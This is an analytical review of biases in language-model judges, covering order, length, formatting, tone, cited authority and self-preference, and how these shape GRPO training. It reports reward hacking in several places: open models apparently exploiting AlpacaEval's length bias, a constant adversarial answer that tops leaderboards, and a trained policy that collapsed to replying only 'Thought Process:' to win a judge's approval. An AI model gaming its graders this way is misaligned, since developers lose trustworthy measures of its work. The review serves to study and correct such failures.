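*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges on answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answers came first and 66 when the same answers came second. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, and its verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 37 pairs. The prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgment.

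Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to create pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%.

The order of the answers affects today's strong judges much less than it affected earlier ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and none had an excess above 6 points. Two judges from 2024 had excesses of 21 and 37 points on the same prompts.

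Cheaper judges, which developers may choose for grading many thousands of answers, vary more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for the small model Qwen3-4B and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare summaries and found a one-sided preference. The verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of these the model chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and swapping the order changed an average of 31% of their verdicts. That figure includes changes between a tie and a preference, and it doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if the comparison were repeated in the same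 order, so it isn't comparable with an excess of 6 points.

Order bias can also return when developers adapt a model for judging. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Most are ordinary language models with extra training, and the typical one costs about 1/37 as much per verdict as a 2026 language-model judge. All eight they tested had an order bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

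#### Close pairs

Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that the bias depends on how much the answers differ in quality. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 46% of the pairs from Vicuna and ChatGPT, but on only 5% of those from Vicuna and the much weaker Alpaca-13B. A preference for the first slot can change a close decision but rarely outweighs a large difference in quality.

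Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured this with newer judges. They used 200 school texts, each with a human score derived from teachers' comparisons of readability. Six judges compared pairs of the texts in both orders. The table shows their consistency rates on the quarter of pairs with the most similar human scores and the quarter with the largest difference.

| Judge | Closest pairs | Most different pairs |
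|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% |

Whether the judge favoured the first or second text depended on the task. When swapping the order of two school texts changed GPT-5.4 mini's choice, it favoured whichever came first 97% of the time. For student essays, the figure was 3%. A developer therefore can't use a judge's order bias on one task to correct its results on another.

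Because the bias depends on how close the two answers are, a test can miss it. *Judging the Judges* found almost no order bias in its five judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but it used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also gave a tie whenever the answers were identical, yet they often gave inconsistent verdicts when the answers were only similar.

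Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency on close pairs. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each text has a strength and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

When two texts are nearly equal in strength, each has about an even chance of winning, so a reversed verdict is weak evidence about the quality of either. Such reversals average out over many comparisons. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, but its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, and its ranking correlated at 0.69.

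This is a good argument about rankings, but it applies only partly to training. The answers in a GRPO group all come from the same policy and respond to the same prompt, so many pairs are probably close in quality. Each answer also takes part in only a few comparisons before the update.

#### Testing the corrections

Telling the judge to ignore the order did not work in 2023 and does not work for typed decision models. The usual correction is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call it a tie. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on judges, this rule is also common when judges' preferences are used for training. Wang and colleagues average the scores from the two orders instead. Choosing the order at random and running each comparison once takes half as many runs and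 removes the bias on average, but it does not correct individual verdicts.

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it does not make the judge much more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared six gradings in one order with three in each order. GPT-4's accuracy against the human majority rose from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. With 80 questions, these gains amount to one or two questions.

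*Judging the Judges* found that calling a tie raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on ordinary questions. But on a set where one answer was clearly better and the other looked more appealing, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. If a reward program gave each answer half a point for a tie, the loss would be smaller in training than in a test that counts these ties as errors.

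### Length

The effect of length is harder to isolate, since extra words usually add content or reduce clarity. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

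*Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler and about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one. The paper's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that prefers the longer answer in 60% of cases and the shorter in 20%, with ties in the rest, scores +0.40. The table also gives scores from a similar formatting test, which compared plain text with Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists.

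| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Some judges prefer long answers, but others do not, and newer ones may prefer shorter answers. Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answer in each pair, so a judge biased against padding would pass their test perfectly because its bias favors the right answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer, and all five of their 2026 judges then changed more verdicts than repetition could explain.

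Whether this is a bias is debatable. Both answers in each of these pairs were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, so the padding may have removed its only advantage. But if length affects a judge's verdicts more than clarity does, training on those verdicts will push a policy toward brevity, and it might leave out things readers need.

#### When longer answers are better

Longer answers may win because they are better, and in the best-known data people prefer them too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the votes that Zheng and colleagues had collected and found that length was strongly correlated with winning for both human experts and GPT-4. But a correlation in ordinary answers can't separate the effect of length from that of the content that usually comes with it. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) criticises earlier padding tests for the same reason, since padding may have changed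 the quality of the answers. In its own test of 11 judges on safety questions, verbosity moved win rates by less than 2.5%, while order moved them by 4% to 30%.

*Judging the Judges* addressed this problem with a second set of 25 pairs. Each pair consisted of a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges correctly preferred the longer answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models had also rewarded length in the first test, where the extra text was filler, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded it only when it added something.

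People's own preference for longer answers is also a weak defence of a judge used in training. People may like longer answers because, in the answers they usually see, length comes with detail. A policy can break that link by adding words without detail. There is some evidence that this happened on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The developers had not corrected for length because their data showed a similar bias in people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI systems then exploited the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

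Dubois and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers had a large effect on its win rate against its own normal answers. The win rate was 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise, 50.0% when it was given no instruction about length, and 64.3% when it was asked to be as detailed as possible.

#### Length control

Dubois and colleagues corrected the leaderboard by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

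P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The model term is the general difference in strength between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

Here φ is a coefficient that the regression estimates for each model, and tanh is a curve that levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

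If the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is 0, the judge's predicted win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seems better than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

On the real data, win rates ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones before the correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with public votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models scored lower, including one with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, which fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider these drops consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

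The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, which is doubtful if a question needs a long answer and the baseline's was too short. It uses one coefficient per model, so a given difference in length has the same effect on the odds for a recipe as for a programming question. It also can't distinguish between a model whose longer answers win because of their length and one that writes more when it knows more. In the second case, the correction would remove credit that the model deserved. Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't rule this out, since Arena voters may favour length themselves.

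The length correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the strong ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

Length control was designed for leaderboards, where each model has hundreds of verdicts. Dubois and colleagues suggested it could also be used in training but did not try it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a different approach, which adjusts the judge's output after it is produced and reduces errors related to both order and length.

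### Formatting, tone and cited authority

In *Judging the Judges*, formatting heavily swayed four of the five judges, which preferred the Markdown version of an answer 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. The paired answers had identical content, and each format appeared in both positions. To check whether Markdown simply makes text easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs, and they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. This human sample is small, but most of the judges favored formatting much more than the two people did.

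A judge that prefers the better-formatted of two equally good answers can still reject a well-formatted wrong one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges pairs in which the wrong answer had equations, headings and labels while the correct answer was plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 98% of the time, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 95% and Google's Gemma 4 91%. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant, the judges chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

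As with order, surface features mostly decide cases that are otherwise close. Lukassen and colleagues could observe this directly because typed decision models output a probability with each verdict. Across most of their tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

Emotional tone and citations are exceptions, and both also reversed confident verdicts. Ye and colleagues found that judges generally prefer answers without emotion. A fearful tone did the most harm, while a cheerful one did little. Lukassen and colleagues found the same aversion in newer judges. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language-model judges were also biased. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which could explain some of the effect.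 *Safer or Luckier?* found a related effect with apologetic wording, which moved the win rates of 9 of its 11 judges by more than 2%, and those of 5 by more than 10%.

The evidence on citations conflicts. Lukassen and colleagues cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that fake references and rich formatting influence both human and language-model judges. Ye and colleagues found that invented books and quotations could sway judges, and that invented web addresses had less effect. In Yin and colleagues' test, wrong answers came with made-up studies, institutions and academic jargon. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 79% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 71% and Gemma 4 in 51%, which is no better than chance.

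Lukassen and colleagues' test found the opposite effect, with typed decision models penalizing answers that had an invented citation. Adding one to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The 2026 language-model judges also made more errors when the better answer had the citation.

The difference probably comes from the test material. Lukassen and colleagues attached citations to ordinary user questions, where some of them looked implausible. Yin and colleagues put theirs in answers about common misconceptions, where a reference to a university study looks natural. If so, judges penalize clumsy citations but are still swayed by well-placed ones. Neither study used real sources, so neither can show whether a judge that penalizes fake citations also penalizes real ones.

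Claims about how good an answer is can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that most people preferred one of the answers, and the 2024 judges kept only 61% to 79% of their verdicts. The added sentence resembles self-praise, except that it comes from outside the answer. By Lukassen and colleagues' criterion, none of the 2026 language-model judges were biased in this test, but five of the eight typed decision models were.

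### Warnings, self-criticism and reasoning

Yin and colleagues tried two simple corrections. They either named the bias in the prompt and warned the judge about it, or had the judge review its own verdict for signs of that bias and then decide again. The first row of the table gives the consistency rate after swapping, and the other rows give the share of correct verdicts. Each cell shows the results for the standard prompt, the warning and the self-review.

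| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 87%, 86%, 92% | 84%, 86%, 88% |
| Length | 94%, 95%, 99% | 76%, 75%, 92% |
| Cited authority | 79%, 91%, 84% | 51%, 75%, 66% |
| Confident tone | 99%, 99%, 99% | 93%, 96%, 96% |
| Formatting | 98%, 97%, 98% | 91%, 91%, 96% |

The study does not report the judges' scores on the same questions without the misleading features, so a score of 79% does not mean a bias of 21 points. The improvements after a warning are better evidence of bias, because a warning adds no knowledge about the question. Gemma 4's gain of 24 points suggests that the citations had misled it in many cases.

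Self-review helped less with citations because Claude Opus 4.6 typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict to be unbiased. Self-review corrected 28 of the model's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62.

Both methods work best when someone knows which bias to look for. Claude's self-review raised its score on the length test from 94.0% to 94.8% when the instruction was to look for "any systematic bias", to 98.6% when the instruction named length, and to 97.8% when it listed all seven biases in the study. The list is more practical for a developer who doesn't know which bias matters.

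Having a judge reason before its verdict reduces some biases but not others. In *Judging the Judges*, a step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the preference remained. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that leaving out written reasoning reduced cases of extreme order bias in pairwise comparisons, but that when a judge ranked a whole list, comparing the answers in pairs first reduced the bias.

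Recent models that reason by default can also be biased. Yin and colleagues left default reasoning on in their three judges, and cited authority still misled them. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study wrote an explanation before each verdict and had little order bias, but typed decision models, which write nothing, had a lot. The two kinds of judge also differ in training and in the form of the request, so the explanations may not be the reason for the difference. Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't identify the cause.

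### What a policy can control

These biases affect training differently because the policy controls the length and style of its answer but not where the program places it. If the program shuffles the order, an order bias helps an answer in some comparisons and hurts it in others, regardless of its content, so the policy can't learn to exploit that bias.

Shuffling the answers still leaves noise in the reward. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer it reads might compare eight equally good answers. If it compares every pair once in random order, each answer has a one-half chance of winning each of its seven comparisons, and the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19 by chance alone. GRPO computes advantages from these differences as if they reflected quality, so some answers receive a large advantage despite being no better than the others. If the judge instead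 compares each pair in both orders and disagreements count as ties, all eight answers have a win rate of one half and the policy doesn't change. Using both orders is better, but it doubles the number of comparisons in a format that is already slow.

A fixed order is fairly safe when the program compares each of the policy's answers with the same opponent. If the policy's answer always comes first, the bias raises the reward of the whole group, and GRPO removes most of that increase when it subtracts the group's mean. But if the judge is strongly biased, it may accept every answer, which would leave no differences in reward to learn from. Judges that score one answer at a time avoid this bias because they don't compare answers in any order.

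The policy controls the length and style of its answers, and a judge biased toward certain lengths or styles favors them in every group. Suppose eight answers deserve the same score of 7.0, but the judge gives the four with bullet points 7.1. The mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so after normalization the answers with bullet points get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if the judge had accepted the first four and rejected the rest. A bias too small to matter in an evaluation can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in scores when the answers are otherwise scored equally.

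Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce a judge's bias. The standard error of a win rate between evenly matched responses falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000. But if a preference for bulleted lists adds 5 percentage points to the win rate, it still adds 5 after 10,000 comparisons, and by then the policy has had many more opportunities to learn it.

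Tests that count changed verdicts can also miss biases that shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effects of order, citations, emotional tone and alleged majorities. On 19% to 24% of prompts, a typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. Verdicts reversed about as often. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a developer who uses the probability as a reward would pass these shifts on to the policy. The same applies to the expected score that some developers use instead.

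A judge's bias against a feature can shape a policy as much as a bias toward one. If a judge lowers scores for citations because it misclassifies them as fabricated, the policy can get a higher reward by leaving out its sources, including real ones. A judge that penalizes emotional language could train a policy to sound detached even when a user is in distress.

Shuffling the order of answers works even if nobody knows which position the judge prefers or how strongly. Length and style biases have no equivalent fix, because a program can't shuffle an answer's wording. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features, such as lists, but a developer would first have to identify each one and find a way to measure it.

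## Preference for the judge's own text and that of related models

A judge may also favour answers that read like its own. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own output higher than independent graders do. The comparison with independent graders matters because a strong model's answers are often better than its competitors', in which case the model is right to rank them first when it acts as judge.

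### Measuring the gap

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena as the independent standard. They took pairs in which the judge itself had written one of the two answers and calculated

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, if people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer, if people prefer the other one)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but on only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives it a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges in the study. A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0.

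A judge with no self-preference could get a similar figure. Suppose GPT-4's answers were really better in 95% of the pairs, and that people and the judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, independently and regardless of which model wrote it. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs. The judge would agree with them on 90% of those pairs but on only 36% of the others, since most votes against GPT-4 would be human mistakes. The formula would give a bias of 0.54. The same effect would produce a negative score for a weak model that loses most of its comparisons, and three small open models in the study did score below zero.

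*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early measurements of self-preference in general can mistake correct judgments for bias. A model that always outperforms a much weaker one can correctly prefer its own answers every time and still appear biased.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested for self-preference without human votes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each model then compared its own summaries with the others'. If two models each give their own summary a 60% chance of being the better one, the figures add up to 120%, so at least one must be too high, whatever the real quality of the summaries. The sum exceeded 100% for every pair of models. At least one model in each pair was therefore biased, although the sum doesn't show which.

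All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. They also tended to score people's summaries below those of other models, so part of the effect may reflect a general preference for machine-written text or a real difference in quality.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for those summaries rose in proportion.

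In another test, the prompt stated which model had written each summary, sometimes falsely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever summary was labelled as theirs on one of the two sets of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. Panickssery and colleagues caution that the correlation between recognition and preference does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They use "recognition" to mean only the ability to tell texts apart, and do not claim that a model has a concept of itself.

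Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, which is that judges prefer familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

If a model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4. If each probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity means that the model could easily have written the text, so its own output usually has low perplexity.

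One study grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the judge, and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most of the six open models tested favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. Once perplexity was taken into account, most judges' choices depended little on whether they had written one of the answers. On this account, a judge favours its own text only because that text is familiar, and it would favour equally familiar text by anyone else just as much.

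The evidence for this is limited because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Perplexity would then account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in the judges' preferences.

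The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date, but why a judge prefers its own text still matters for training. If the reason is that the text is familiar to the judge, a policy can gain reward by writing like the judge, even if the two models are unrelated.

### Tests with checkable answers

Tasks with a known correct answer make it possible to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two rates:

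- justified share = pairs where the judge picks its own answer and is right / all pairs where it picks its own answer
- harmful propensity = pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer / all pairs where its own answer is wrong

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the judges, had a justified share of 97% in mathematics, meaning that its own answer was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose it. Its harmful propensity was 86%, meaning that when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, a judge that is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, always chooses its own answer in those 96, and chooses it 86% of the time in the other four would have a justified share of about 97%.

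Judges that were better at solving problems were more accurate overall but also had a higher harmful propensity, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge. A later study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), also found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it.

A high harmful propensity may be unrelated to authorship. A model that gives a wrong answer will often also judge that answer correct, and would probably prefer it even if it came from another source. To isolate self-preference, researchers have to compare the judge's errors on its own output with its errors on other models' output.

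Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for rubric judges. They calculated

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own output / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' output

A lenient judge still has a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient with all models. The first two columns of the table use criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. The third uses HealthBench's medical rubrics. Nobody had labelled those answers, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges.

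| Judge | Following instructions | Passing code tests | Medical rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code can result from a modest rate of accepting its own failures, because it hardly ever accepts those of other models. It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The tests that its own programs fail are likely to be hard ones, which could also raise the ratio, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted when they controlled for difficulty. On the instruction task, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53, so the excess over 1 could easily be due to chance.

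Clear criteria don't prevent self-preference, though it is far from universal. Judges showed much more of it when comparing two answers than when using rubrics or giving single scores. On the medical rubrics, self-preference affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy, and criteria that describe faults more than those that describe merits. GPT-5 overrated its own medical answers by about 4 points relative to the panel of judges.

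The two studies differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that harmful propensity fell when judges reasoned step by step, and fell further in models trained to reason at length. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference on the instruction task when reasoning models were run at higher effort.

### Students and relatives of the judge

Many developers train models on text that a stronger model has written. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours its "student", the paper's term for a model trained on the judge's own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

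The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than with the rival's teacher. For each student, it is

(win rate from own teacher − mean of the two teachers' win rates) / mean of the two teachers' win rates

and the final score is the average for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

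With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The second student, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. The bias appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. If so, choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee different preferences.

The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

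| Relation between judge and data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's text, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Data source trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was almost as strong when the judge's text had passed through an intermediate model. A developer who trains on data of unknown origin may therefore unknowingly have a policy closely related to the judge.

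The judges identified their students' answers with 30% to 53% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students' answers evidently had distinctive features, and the judges favoured those features without being able to identify the source. Recognition does not easily explain this preference, and familiarity fits it better.

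When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutral formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. Style and formatting seem to account for much, but not all, of the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also explores response style as a way to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks.

Models can also resemble each other in what they get wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa. It compares the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question with the probability expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers then had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers to the same questions without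 a reference answer.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this is because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

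Without a reference answer, a judge will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, which could explain this result without any preference for familiar style. A reliable reference answer should prevent many of these errors, but would do little about such a preference.

### When judge and policy are related

In GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the same policy, so a constant bonus for the judge's own family cancels out, as a judge's general harshness does. Using a judge from a different family than the policy is the obvious precaution, but it isn't needed to remove that bonus. The harmful propensity that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't carry over directly to GRPO either, because it concerns a choice between the judge's answer and another model's.

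The bias doesn't cancel when verdicts are yes or no. If a judge already accepts every correct answer, any leniency towards its own family benefits only wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 5% of wrong answers from unrelated models and 30% of those from its own family. A wrong answer from a related policy is then six times as likely to earn the reward. This makes Pombal and colleagues' ratio the more relevant measure for training.

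Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy can reverse the direction of training. Suppose six of eight answers contain an error that the judge also makes, and two are correct. The judge accepts the six and rejects the two, which gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. The update then makes the correct answer less likely. A judge unrelated to the policy is less likely to share the error, which is probably the best reason to use one.

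Changing the judge does less to reduce a preference for familiar text, because some answers in a group will still resemble the new judge's writing more than others. If the judge and policy start as the same model, the most familiar answers are the ones the policy already tends to write, so training would reinforce its habits and make its answers less varied. With an unrelated judge, training would move the policy towards that judge's style.

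These effects on training are inferred from tests that did not train any model with reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues mention the risk of a feedback loop in which models learn to satisfy their own preferences instead of improving, but they did not measure this effect.

Li, Sun and colleagues made the closest measurement. In one experiment, GPT-4o or Gemini chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the student only on those choices. They used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on the large models' text. A judge's choices alone can therefore pass on some of its preferences, though much less than its text does. The experiment used one small model and a fixed set of choices. Reinforcement learning uses new verdicts at every step, which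 could let a small preference accumulate.

Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar. This supports choosing a dissimilar judge, but the labels were examples to imitate, not rewards. A direct test would train the same policy by reinforcement learning, once against a related judge and once against an unrelated one, which neither study did.

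The choice of judge also affects measured progress. GRPO removes the constant bonus from the updates but not from the scores, so a policy looks better than it is when a related model grades it against other models. If the policy has also learned the training judge's preferences, a reference judge from the same family as the training judge is likely to score the change as an improvement.

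## Empty answers and single symbols accepted as correct

Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution", even when their prompt includes the correct answer for comparison. This differs from favouring length, style or familiar text, where the judge is still choosing among real answers.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that returned the same irrelevant text to every instruction. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, this constant answer had a win rate of 76.9%, which the length correction raised to 86.5% because the text was short. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers from 1 to 10, the constant answer got 9.55, compared with 8.96 for the best model.

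The researchers had designed that text to confuse the judge. Plainer constant answers, containing self-praise or a request to be picked, had win rates below 1%. In 2024 it was still reasonable to think that an empty answer could succeed only if an attacker had designed it to fool the judge.

### A training run that collapsed

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn to exploit its judge during training without a deliberate attack. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer and replying yes or no. During training, the smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model drifted far from its starting point despite a small penalty for drift in the reward.

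The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with only "Thought Process:". Most of the remaining replies were versions of "Let's solve this problem step by step", also without a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

The collapse makes sense given that reward. A real attempt received it only if the judge marked its result as matching the reference answer, while an opening phrase alone received it about nine times out of ten, whatever the question. Many worked solutions begin with such a phrase, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop after it.

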